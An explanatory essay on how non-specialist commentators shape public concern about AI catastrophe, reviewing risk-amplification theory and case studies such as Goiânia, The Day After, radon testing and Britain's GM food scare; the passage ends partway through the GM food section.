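# How non-specialist technology commentators affect public concern about AI catastrophe

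## How public alarm about a hazard grows or fades

AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Nobody has lived through one, so people's beliefs about it come from what others tell them. Many of those others do no research on AI, but host podcasts, write columns, make videos or invest in technology companies. Whether they change public opinion is a fairly new question, but scholars of risk perception have studied why news of some dangers causes alarm and news of others causes little concern since the 1970s, mostly in connection with nuclear power, toxic waste, food scares and disease.

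"Alarm" covers three things that a commentator could affect separately. Concern is how worried a person is about a hazard, or how likely they think it is. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things that a person or a legislature thinks need attention. Someone can think AI might well kill everyone and still rank it below rent and hospital waiting lists when a pollster asks what the government should work on. Trust is how far people believe a safety claim, meaning a statement by a company or official that a technology is safe or that its makers are developing it safely.

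### Who counts as a non-specialist commentator

A non-specialist commentator is someone who speaks about technology to a general audience and has no research record in AI. In most cases, it is enough to check that the person regularly addresses people outside the field and has never published AI research or held a job doing it. It doesn't matter whether the person is famous, clever, right or rich from software.

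The people who pass this test work in different ways. A podcast host influences listeners mostly by choosing guests and questions, and may talk to one guest for hours without making a single claim about AI. A columnist or newsletter writer has to make claims, usually in about a thousand words, and so condenses other people's arguments into a verdict. An investor may own part of the companies being discussed, and audiences may take business success as a sign that the investor understands the technology. A video creator works with pictures, music and a title that has to attract clicks, and depends heavily on how a platform ranks the video.

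Risk scholars use the term "amplification station" for a person or organisation that receives news of a hazard, selects and reshapes it, and passes it on. The distinction between a source and a station is less clear when a specialist makes news. Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company and says publicly that the company is reckless. The researcher is a source, because the resignation is the news. A host who interviews the researcher a week later is a station, because the host did not create the news but chose the guest, steered the conversation, cut the recording and wrote the title. People can also change roles. A specialist who starts a podcast acts as a station, and a host who has interviewed fifty researchers becomes a source for listeners when he or she begins to offer a personal estimate of the odds of extinction. Neither change affects who counts as a specialist, because the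 two-question test classifies people by their record, while "source" and "station" describe what they did on one occasion.

### From an event to its ripples

The idea of a station comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which tried to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes provoke huge public reactions. It proposed that stations, the people and institutions that pass on news of a hazard, strengthen or weaken the public response to it. Its main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power.

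The process begins with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak, the discovery of pollution, or a report that people have been exposed to something harmful. In *Chalara and the Social Amplification of Risk*, a review for the British government of the reaction to a fungus that kills ash trees, Pidgeon and Barnett (2013) also count hypothesised accidents, which allows the framework to cover AI catastrophe. They add that an actual or hypothesised event stays irrelevant or local in its impact unless somebody communicates it to the wider society.

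A single message can carry several layers of meaning. Kasperson and colleagues use the example of an air pollutant. The factual layer is how many milligrams a factory emits each day and who measured it. The other layers are the inference that the emission threatens health, the judgement that it exceeds the allowable level, and symbols such as "big business" that bring their own associations. The resigning researcher's letter has the same layers. The fact is that someone left a job. Readers supply, or find in the text, the inference that something is wrong inside the company, and the whistleblower is a symbol with its own associations.

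Stations then process the signal. The 1988 list of stations includes the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders within social groups, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each takes in only a fraction of what arrives, interprets it with mental shortcuts, attaches values to it, checks the interpretation with its own circle and sends out a new message suited to the audience it expects. A station can therefore alter a signal both when receiving it and when recoding it. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or deleting symbols was the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message.

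"The Social Amplification of Risk" lists four attributes of information that affect how the public responds to a hazard. The first is volume. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied coverage of Three Mile Island and of Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside a chemical dump, and argued that the quantity of stories helped define the issues. Balanced coverage may not help much, since it is unclear whether reassuring claims can offset frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The second attribute is dispute. When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and official spokespeople lose credibility. On this account, a host who stages a fair debate between a worried AI researcher and an unworried one is still exposing the audience to dispute. The third is dramatisation, as when reports from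 Three Mile Island warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. The fourth is symbolic connotation, such as the association of the word "nuclear" with a mushroom cloud.

These ideas were presented as hypotheses in 1988, and some experimental support came later. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain of ten. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) report in *The social amplification of risk framework* that the messages became shorter, less accurate and less alike as they travelled. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe this result as social risk amplification. A podcast's million listeners all hear the same words directly from the speaker, so the experiment bears more on what those listeners then tell their friends.

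The public's response depends partly on what an event seems to imply about future harm, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because trains are familiar and well understood. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more if people believe that nobody has the system under control and worse is coming. Two of Kasperson and colleagues' examples fit AI companies closely. They suggest that when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people conclude that the managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted. And when regulators say that a contaminant in the water poses only very low risks compared with others, this safety claim can lower trust, because people may take it to mean that the managers do not care who gets hurt.

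People then protest, stop buying, move away or write to legislators. Their actions produce ripple effects, which are consequences beyond the people directly harmed, such as lost sales, new laws, higher insurance costs or distrust of a whole industry. Other groups notice and respond in turn, so the effects can spread some distance from the original event, as they did after the 1987 radiation accident at Goiânia in Brazil. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25 per cent. Ripple effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running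 a reactor.

### The same process in reverse

Attenuation, or dampening, is the weakening of public response to a hazard as news of it is passed on. The same stations that can add volume, drama and symbols can also leave them out. The 1988 paper lists indoor radon, smoking, driving without seat belts and aflatoxins (carcinogenic poisons that moulds produce) in peanut butter as well-documented hazards that drew little public interest. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could get through a day while attending to every risk. But people may then fail to protect themselves, and the ripple effects also stop, so no demand for regulation reaches the legislature.

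Experts can be the first to dampen concern about one part of a hazard, even as they amplify concern about another. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater, which the country was anxious about at the time. Reporters, politicians and the public therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

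Public concern about a hazard can change quickly, as it did with the ash fungus. The fungus had been spreading west across Europe for 10 to 15 years, but in 2011 it was still not on Britain's national risk register, the media seldom mentioned tree health, and few people knew of any threat. In autumn 2012, inspectors confirmed infections at several British sites. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting a national emergency and the government had convened its crisis committee. Pidgeon and Barnett observe that in many such crises the risk changes less than the social setting around it. In this case the disease had reached Britain, so the change in response was not purely social, but newspapers could have reported its slow advance across Europe at any time in the previous decade.

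Commentators may dampen concern about AI catastrophe openly, through ridicule or reassurance, or silently, by never inviting guests who would warn about it. Silent omission leaves no recording to analyse, which is one reason to expect research on commentators to focus more on those who raise the alarm.

### Attention, frames, cues and cascades

The 1988 framework covers concern, salience and trust together, so it doesn't predict any one of them in particular. Four narrower ideas make more specific predictions.

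People tend to rank the issues the media cover most as the most important, an effect called agenda-setting. A host who discusses AI every week may therefore move it up listeners' list of problems without persuading anyone that the danger is large. The coverage probably also raises concern somewhat, since people's estimates of how many die from each major cause of death are related to how much coverage that cause receives. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis opens an often short window for legislative reform, which lawmakers can use only if workable proposals are already in circulation.

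Framing an issue means emphasizing some aspects of it over others, and the effect depends on which ones. In 2012, British newspapers compared the ash fungus with Dutch elm disease, which had devastated the country's elms in the 1970s. That comparison encourages concern about the trees. The newspapers also asked whether someone could have prevented the outbreak, which encourages distrust of the officials in charge. A commentator on AI can similarly focus on machines escaping control or on companies neglecting safety.

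An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that tells followers which side to take. Such cues predict higher concern in one camp and lower concern in the other, so the public can split while the average in a survey hardly moves. Trust may divide the same way if followers come to see a company as a friend or an enemy. Kasperson and colleagues expected a similar division once a risk becomes central to a political campaign. They expected partisans to harden their views and interpret later news according to their allegiances, even when that news conflicts with what they already think.

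The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea of the availability cascade. It builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that this habit interacts with social pressure to create a self-reinforcing process: people voice a belief, others hear it more often and find it more plausible, and so more people voice it. People join the process for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. If one person reads a study and tells a second, who tells a third, a fourth who hears all three express worry may count three pieces of evidence when there is only one. Joining in is rational for someone with no better information, while people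 who have good information of their own may not be swayed. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe.

A cascade should raise concern and, through public demand for regulation, salience. But the reputational motive makes concern harder to measure. Some of the worry that people express to an interviewer may come from a wish to sound respectable, and people may also keep quiet about a fear that their friends would laugh at.

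Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who set out to start cascades, and found them in government, the media, charities and business. Environmental groups pointed to Love Canal and Chernobyl when they wanted tighter rules, and people acting for corporations publicised huge punitive damages awards when they wanted to limit lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein held that such campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss a neglected problem, but sometimes do great harm by spreading false beliefs. In *Availability Cascades*, a post in his newsletter, the investor Marc Andreessen called their theory the most important idea he had met in 20 years. He opened the post with H. L. Mencken's line that practical politics keeps the populace alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary. That line fits the harmful campaigns but leaves out the useful ones, so Andreessen's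 epigraph reflected only part of the theory he was passing on.

### Amplified compared with what?

Two commentaries in the same journal issue as the original paper criticized the word "amplification". One was Steve Rayner's *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988), and the other was by Arie Rip, who asked in his title whether anyone should counteract social amplification. Busby and Onggo (2012) describe both clearly in *Managing the social amplification of risk*. Rayner objected that an amplifier needs an input. Speaking of amplifying a risk suggests that a true signal exists outside society and that society then distorts it, which is hard to accept where expertise is lacking or experts disagree. Rip worried that officials who believe the public has amplified a risk would try to correct the public, when the expert assessment may be wrong.

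*It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 James Hutton Institute essay on a cruise ship in trouble off Norway, illustrates a practical problem with the framework. A researcher can count how often the word "Zika" appears on Twitter during an outbreak, but the framework provides no way to judge how many mentions are too many. People may agree on whether the public worried too much or too little only after disaster has struck or passed by. The essay gives the example of the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, after which a consensus formed that the risk had gone unnoticed.

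The objection is stronger for AI catastrophe than for almost any hazard in the older literature. Ships, aircraft and reactors have accident records, however patchy, and foresters could watch ash trees die in one country after another before the fungus reached Britain. AI catastrophe has no such record and, by its nature, could not build up a long one. Specialists have to rely on judgement instead of frequencies, and their judgements conflict. A critic who says that a podcast host has inflated the danger of extinction and an admirer who says that the host has finally brought worry up to the proper level are both comparing listeners' worry with a figure that nobody has.

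The framework's defenders reply that it never claimed to have such a figure. The 1988 paper states outright that there is no "true" risk to set against a "distorted" one, and that amplification sometimes corrects for what a narrow technical assessment leaves out. Pidgeon and Barnett call it a first-order mistake to assume that the real risk is low and the public misinformed. They cite the 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York, which killed 146 workers. The outrage that followed was clearly amplification, and it brought fire and workplace safety reforms that the city badly needed. They also point out that what counts as a proportionate response differs from one group to another. During the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, giving up beef was an easy precaution for a family but a disaster for farmers.

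This answers Rip better than it answers Rayner. The disclaimer comes a few pages after an opening that defines the puzzle in terms of risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts". Roger Kasperson (2012) restated the framework in much the same terms in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*. If expert assessment determines which cases count as puzzling, it serves as the baseline despite the disclaimer about truth.

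Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, make a more thorough repair by giving up the baseline. They treat amplification as something people accuse one another of when their responses differ. The fieldwork behind this idea, which Busby and Onggo also describe, consisted of ten focus groups and a set of interviews about animal diseases that can infect humans. Participants included farmers, mothers of young children, vets, officials, virologists and journalists. Each group tended to treat its own view as sound and to find reasons why everyone else exaggerated or played down the danger. The researchers had expected lay people to correct their first impressions when they heard from experts, but found no evidence that they did. Some participants thought the media were sensationalising bird flu, while others, especially virologists, thought the media were understating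 it out of ignorance. When Busby and Onggo built these habits into a computer simulation, the simulated groups' opinions moved much further apart than they did under the standard account. The simulation had only two actors, so it shows that such habits could drive opinions apart, but not how large the effect is among real people.

Commentators can still be said to amplify the public response to a hazard if they raise it above what it would have been without them, and to dampen it if they lower it. Neither term implies that the resulting level of worry is mistaken. Researchers can at least try to measure the effect by comparing people who heard the message with similar people who did not, or with the same people beforehand. They do not need to know the probability of extinction to do this.

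### The framework after social media

The 1988 paper was written with newspapers and television in mind. In the 2022 revision, Roger Kasperson and his new co-authors, Thomas Webler, Bonnie Ram and Jeannette Sutton, added social media platforms to the list of amplification stations and named influencers as an example of the opinion leaders already on it. Podcast hosts and video creators clearly fit that category. The revision also notes that people who pass on news of a risk online may be promoting themselves at the same time, and that people can amplify or play down benefits as well as risks, so an investor who talks up what AI will do for medicine is also amplifying.

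Ranking software on online platforms determines which messages spread, and Kasperson and colleagues leave open whether amplification by algorithm is still social. They report evidence that the same medium can make one audience more worried and another less worried at the same time. They also review ripple effects, including a loss of trust that spread from one technology to another. In UK workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air, participants kept returning to the controversy over fracking for gas. A common refrain was "But they told us it was safe," and the controversy damaged their trust in assurances about carbon removal, an unrelated technology.

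The revision presents its ideas as a conceptual framework, not a theory. It acknowledges critics who say that the framework cannot be tested and only organises events after they have happened, and it answers that a framework can be useful without making predictions if it helps researchers find hypotheses to test. It identifies more than 50 articles on the framework since 2003, most of them about amplification rather than attenuation. Much of that work uses media coverage as evidence, and researchers have put more effort into measuring the coverage than into finding out how it changes people's minds. Pidgeon and Barnett had already warned British officials that media reporting is weak evidence of what the public believes. The same caution applies to download figures and view counts, which measure how far a signal travelled but not whether it made anyone more worried.

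## Radiation: an accident, a television film and a local news campaign

### Goiânia, 1987

In September 1987 two scrap collectors went into an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people in central Brazil, and took apart a machine once used to treat cancer with radiation. At a junkyard they cut open the capsule inside it and found a glowing material that contained caesium-137, which is highly radioactive. Children rubbed the material on their skin, and workers took it home to show their friends. Nearly two weeks passed before anyone worked out why people were falling ill. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl who had swallowed some of the material with her food.

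The anthropologist John Petterson visited the city that November and again the following April. In *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988), he counted 249 people with some contamination. Of these, 120 had it only on their shoes or clothing, and doctors considered 20 cases serious at some point. Yet 125,800 people, more than a tenth of the city, queued to be checked with a Geiger counter, although the authorities had not asked them to come and tried to talk them out of it. About one in 500 had any contamination, and almost all the significant cases were among scrap collectors or the relatives and friends of the first victims. Of the first 60,000 people screened, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated.

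The economic damage reached people who had never been near the caesium. Within two weeks, wholesale prices for some of the state's farm products fell by as much as half, although the crops and cattle came from outside the city and nobody ever found contamination in them. Prices for textiles and other manufactured goods fell by about 40 per cent. Hotels in Goiânia that were normally almost full had about 40 per cent of their rooms empty for six weeks, and a hot-springs resort an hour's drive away lost a similar share of its guests for a time. House prices, rents and land prices fell most near the contaminated sites, though Petterson gives no percentage for them. He estimated the loss in taxed sales for October and November at roughly 1 billion cruzados. He converted this to $7 million in the report but to $20 million in an article of the same year, *The Reality of Perception*, so the dollar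 figures are not much use. The percentages in the two accounts agree closely.

Petterson found that wholesalers drove down farm prices by telling farmers that produce from the state of Goiás would be very hard to sell. They bought it at a steep discount and resold it elsewhere in Brazil at nearly normal prices. Towards the end of the first month the farmers found out and agreed on a minimum price. By January prices had recovered to about 90 per cent of their old level, where they remained in April. Lost sales can therefore overstate public concern, because traders may be exploiting a fear that consumers hardly feel.

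After the accident, hotels in other cities turned away Goiânia's residents, some pilots refused to fly with them on board, and more than 8,000 people obtained official certificates that they or their goods were uncontaminated. In a May 1988 survey of 1,457 people, 13.7 per cent of respondents in Goiânia, where residents had lived with the clean-up, feared another nuclear accident, compared with 81.6 per cent in the surrounding communities.

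Petterson dates the panic to a television programme. Goiânia's newspapers had reported the incident by 28 September, with little public reaction. On 1 October a respected journalist in São Paulo presented a long, emotional broadcast, which Petterson considered exaggerated, short of facts and rushed out to beat competitors. People then began leaving Goiânia, and a telephone hotline was soon taking nearly 1,400 calls a day. If he is right, one non-specialist with a large audience set off a national scare about an incident that local papers had already reported.

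But the evidence for this is mostly the order of events. By Petterson's count, the authorities learned of the accident 82 days before the clean-up ended on 21 December, which would be about 30 September. The broadcast and the official emergency therefore began within a day or so of each other, and the sight of technicians with Geiger counters would probably have frightened people even without the broadcast. Petterson had also only begun to analyse the news coverage. Nevada paid for part of his follow-up visit, and it had reason to welcome evidence that a small accident could damage a whole state's economy, because it was resisting a federal plan to bury nuclear waste there. More residents thought that the coverage had understated the facts (34.1 per cent) than thought it had exaggerated them (27.2 per cent).

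### Does the quantity of coverage matter more than its content?

Mazur, the sociologist who studied coverage of Three Mile Island, hypothesised that opposition to a risky technology depends more on how much the media report on it than on whether the reports are hostile. Even a balanced story reminds its audience that there is a danger to argue about. He would therefore have expected trouble in Goiânia even if the São Paulo broadcast had been sober. By 1994 he thought the evidence for his hypothesis was considerable, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted him as writing that opposition "rises and falls with the volume of reporting".

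Three Mile Island fits the hypothesis because opposition to nuclear power grew even though the journalism was fairly good. According to a summary of Mazur's 1984 study in Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, reporters were generally accurate, and most of their factual errors came from government and business sources. On Mazur's account, more careful reporting could not have prevented that growth unless reporters had also covered the accident less.

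The change was modest, however. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a Resources magazine review of the polls, describes supporters outnumbering opponents by three to one at first and by two to one in October 1978, so some of the decline in support came before the accident five months later. The accident, the most heavily covered reactor accident in American history, increased opposition further, but supporters still outnumbered opponents afterwards.

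The main objection to Mazur is that an accident can cause both the coverage and the opposition. Someone who read only one paragraph about the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island might reasonably have turned against nuclear power, in the same week that the newspapers were full of the story. The political scientist Larry Bartels, in *Messages Received*, made the general point that researchers who compare national trends in coverage and opinion over time usually cannot tell the effect of the media from the effect of the events. Mazur's best answer is the second half of his claim, that opposition also falls when reporters lose interest, even though the reactors have not become any safer. That is some evidence for an effect of coverage, but memories of an accident would also fade at about the same time as the headlines.

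A cleaner test needs a great deal of coverage without an accident behind it.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, set around Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film and its reception. Commentators had argued about the film for weeks beforehand. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreed halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties because they expected it to win people over. Conservatives dreaded the film because they expected much the same effect. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

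The film did not cause the expected hysteria. Overpeck reports that hotlines for distressed viewers stayed largely silent, and that the studio audience in the discussion straight after the film asked calm, well-informed questions, some from notes taken while watching. For *Before and After "The Day After"* (1984), Adams and colleagues surveyed people across the country by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before it and 418 after. They found no change in support for a mutual freeze, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The only clear change favoured President Reagan. The share of people who declined to name either Reagan or his possible opponent Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from nearly 47 per cent before the film to 58 per cent after it. In a later article, *Before and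 after the day after* (1986), the team also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups and found no new movement forming.

Samples of that size would probably be too small to detect a shift of less than about six percentage points, and six per cent of 100 million viewers is six million people. Still, both camps had predicted a much larger shift. According to a 1987 commentary from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), Adams got a similar result from *Amerika*, a later television series that conservatives might have hoped would have the opposite effect. The share of its viewers who thought military spending was too high went from 45 per cent to 42.

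One reason so little changed is that people already believed what the film showed. By 1982 about eight in ten people supported a nuclear freeze in some polls, and hardly anybody needed persuading that nuclear war would be horrible. Reagan made this point himself two days after the broadcast, and added that his policy was meant to prevent such a war. His administration had also responded quickly. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC directly after the film and presented it as an argument for deterrence, the policy of keeping enough weapons to make an attack suicidal. The film did little to contradict him, since it did not favor any particular way of preventing nuclear war, and its makers had removed a reference to American missiles in West Germany and described it as apolitical.

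Viewers responded to the film by favouring the same remedy they had favoured before. A news programme followed two families, the Levys, who supported deterrence, and the Bartons, who supported the freeze. Both thought the film was against deterrence. The Levys dismissed it as propaganda, and the Bartons welcomed it as a slap in the face for the complacent. Neither family could point to a scene that supported or offended their view. Overpeck takes them as an example of audiences who agree on a message but judge it by their existing values. Two families can only illustrate this pattern, but the lack of change in the polls is what one would expect if many households behaved this way.

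These findings all concern policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked about feelings and got a different result. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and surveyed the same people again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war, people's emotions about it, their estimates of its probability and their beliefs about surviving it had all changed substantially. People felt less able to do anything about the danger, thought they were less likely to survive and were less keen to survive. Yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

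Many of these effects appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that publicity about the film contributed to its impact. This could partly explain the conflict with Adams and colleagues, who held their first interviews on the night of the broadcast. People had been hearing about the film for weeks by then, so the baseline would already have included any effect of the controversy. But a change found in both viewers and non-viewers may also have come from other news. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, so Bartels's problem applies here too.

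The longer trend doesn't fit a simple version of Mazur's hypothesis either. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* and the theory of nuclear winter received enormous publicity. A survey on the film limited to policy preferences would have found almost no effect, so research on the effect of a podcast about AI catastrophe should cover more than listeners' views on policy.

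The film's effect on Reagan may have mattered more than its effect on the other 100 million viewers. He saw it before it aired and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediately noticeable effect of the film on his foreign policy, since Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence, which he already favoured. That autumn the Soviets also shot down a Korean airliner, and their military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike. Craig's claim is plausible, but it would be very hard to separate the film's influence on Reagan from that of these other events, and polls of the public could not settle the question.

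### Radon in Washington

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths in the United States each year. The accident in Goiânia killed four people, and a tenth of the city's residents went to be screened. But surveys in New Jersey in 1986, including one of 800 residents across the state, found that the most common response to radon was apathy, according to *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon*.

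*An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990) lists features of radon that could explain this. Nobody can see, smell or taste it. It is natural, so there is no company to blame. Families have lived in their houses for years without noticing any harm, and the cancers take years to develop, kill people one at a time and cannot be traced to the gas with certainty. AI catastrophe resembles radon in that people see no sign of the danger in daily life, but there are well-known companies to blame and a film could dramatise the disaster.

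In the winter of 1988, a local television station in Washington, D.C., led an intensive campaign to get people to test their homes for radon. The media's influence is easier to study here than at Three Mile Island, because the gas had been in the houses all along and no accident had just made the hazard worse. By one measure the campaign was very successful, since people bought over 100,000 test kits.

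Doyle and colleagues sent a follow-up questionnaire to 920 households that had bought kits. They estimated that about 33,000 homes in the area had radon at five or more times the level at which the agency advised action. Only about 400 of those homes, or 1.2 per cent, had undergone convincing repairs as a result of the campaign, and only about a third of their owners tested again to see whether the repair had worked.

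Most of the loss came from the number of steps. A household had to buy a kit, use it and post it to the laboratory, recognise from the result that there might be a problem, do a longer second test, get the house repaired and then test again. If half the households had dropped out at each step, fewer than 2 per cent would have completed all six. The largest loss came at the start, because even 100,000 kits reached only a minority of the homes that needed one. The buyers were also richer, better educated and more likely to have children than the general population. The agency's own booklets may have added to the loss at the repair stage, because some owners apparently concluded from them that opening a basement window or sealing a few cracks would be enough.

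*Protective Responses to Household Risk* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1991), the journal version of the study, found that insensitivity to the level of risk could not explain the low rate of repairs. The more likely obstacle was the kind of work the repairs demanded. A later experiment on radon testing, *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (1998), supports the idea that people move towards a precaution in stages, with different obstacles at each. A vivid warning that helps someone decide to test can be useless to someone who has a bad result and doesn't know whom to call.

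The 1990 report compares Washington with Boulder County, Colorado, where there had been no intensive campaign. Researchers telephoned 303 recent home buyers there, and over 40 per cent said that their house had been tested around the time of the sale, often after an estate agent had given them information. Among tested homes above the agency's action level, 54 per cent were repaired. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.2 per cent in Washington, which covers all homes with very high radon, tested or not. If high-radon homes in Boulder were tested as often as the rest, about a fifth of them were both tested and repaired. The Boulder figures also rely on buyers' own accounts, and 35 of the buyers worked for IBM, which gave its staff information about radon. The gap is large even after generous allowance for these differences. Unlike a viewer of the evening news, a buyer negotiating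 over a house has a deadline, a seller who may pay and a professional on hand.

The campaign therefore persuaded tens of thousands of people to buy a cheap test kit, but very few to pay for expensive repairs. Whether it looks like a great success or a failure depends on whether one counts kit sales or repairs. *Radon Risk and Remediation* (Hevey, 2017) found that rates of testing and repair were still generally low in many countries.

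### What 128 hazards had in common

Single cases can't show whether Goiânia or radon is typical. To find out, researchers at Clark University in Massachusetts, where the social amplification framework originated, assembled data on 128 hazard events, most from the preceding ten years. They compared each event's physical damage, amount of media coverage, public perceptions of the risk, and social and economic consequences. An early summary, *Social amplification of risk*, concluded that amplification substantially and systematically shaped the size and form of the consequences.

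Ortwin Renn and colleagues published a fuller analysis in the *Journal of Social Issues* in 1992. They found that the volume of press coverage was roughly proportional to an event's physical consequences, which makes the press less capricious than its critics suggest. Perceived risk, and the likelihood that groups would mobilise, depended more on how many people had been exposed to a hazard than on how many it had injured or killed. Goiânia fits this well, since only four people died but people across the city could imagine that they had touched the powder.

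The study also gave Mazur's hypothesis only limited support. Once Renn and colleagues allowed for the amount of damage, the volume of coverage was related to how much dread people felt about a hazard but not to their other perceptions of it. This correlation does not show that coverage produced the dread. The study also looked only at events that had already happened, whereas AI catastrophe has no damage for coverage to be in proportion to, and everyone could consider themselves exposed to it.

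## Genetically modified food in Britain, 1998 to 2000

Genetically modified (GM) food was not known to have made anyone in Britain ill when it became the country's leading news story in February 1999. In that respect, this case resembles AI catastrophe more than the Goiânia accident does. Researchers also happened to have asked people about GM food before the coverage peaked, which is rare in studies of public alarm.

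### From tomato paste to the front page

British shoppers were at first fairly relaxed about GM food. Two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996, and it was reasonably popular. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study of media coverage for the British Parliament, traces the change in attitudes to two events in 1996. In March, a minister told the House of Commons that people had probably caught a new form of the fatal brain disease CJD from beef infected with BSE (mad cow disease). That autumn, soya and maize began to arrive from North America with GM and conventional crops mixed together. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the tomato paste, but they would soon be eating unlabelled GM ingredients in many foods without being given a choice.

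Opposition grew during 1998. In April the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products. In June Prince Charles called in a newspaper article for a public debate on whether Britain should allow GM crops. In August the food scientist Arpad Pusztai said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had harmed the immune systems of rats. The Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, where he had done the experiment, suspended him for announcing unpublished results that other scientists had not reviewed.

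In early February 1999 the leader of the Opposition called for a moratorium on GM food and crops, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused. The *Daily Mail* launched a campaign against "Frankenstein" foods on 6 February, and the *Independent on Sunday* launched its own the next day. On 12 February the *Guardian* published a letter from 22 scientists supporting Pusztai, which an environmental organisation had arranged. GM food then stayed on the front pages for more than a week. When Blair said he ate it and that it was safe, the *Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster". In mid-March the major supermarket chains retreated from GM ingredients en masse.

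### What the scientists said and what others added

The 22 scientists wrote that Pusztai had been right to be concerned and that nobody should have attacked or suspended him. Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist at Liverpool University, told BBC radio's *Today* programme that regulators would have to test GM plants in a similar way to medicines. These were calls for caution and more research.

The programme's presenter, John Humphrys, went further, telling listeners that the scientists thought the dangers were even worse than Pusztai had believed. He said GM food could cause "the most horrendous diseases" and destroy the environment, though he stressed the word "could". The *Mirror* applied the unpublished rat result to people, warning of more cancer cases and more deaths in epidemics. By 18 February, less than a week into the coverage, the *Express* had run the front-page headline "Mutant crops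 could kill you".

The phrase "Frankenstein food" suggests a creature that has escaped its maker without making any claim that a scientist could check, so it didn't need a scientific result to support it. This makes it the kind of symbol that Kasperson and colleagues thought so powerful. Durant and Lindsey associate such language with the newspapers that campaigned, but they also quote two headlines with "Frankenstein" in quotation marks from the *Daily Telegraph*, which they count as a paper that only reported.

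Other scientists disagreed with Pusztai. Some held a press conference to ask for an independent evaluation of his results, and the *Independent* printed an extremely critical review of the potato work by Tom Sanders, a professor of nutrition at King's College London. Newspapers could also present the same document very differently. When a government advisory committee published a report on how GM crops might affect farmland wildlife, the *Guardian* announced that "Gene crops could spell extinction for birds", while the headline in the *Times* was "Wildlife risks to be investigated".

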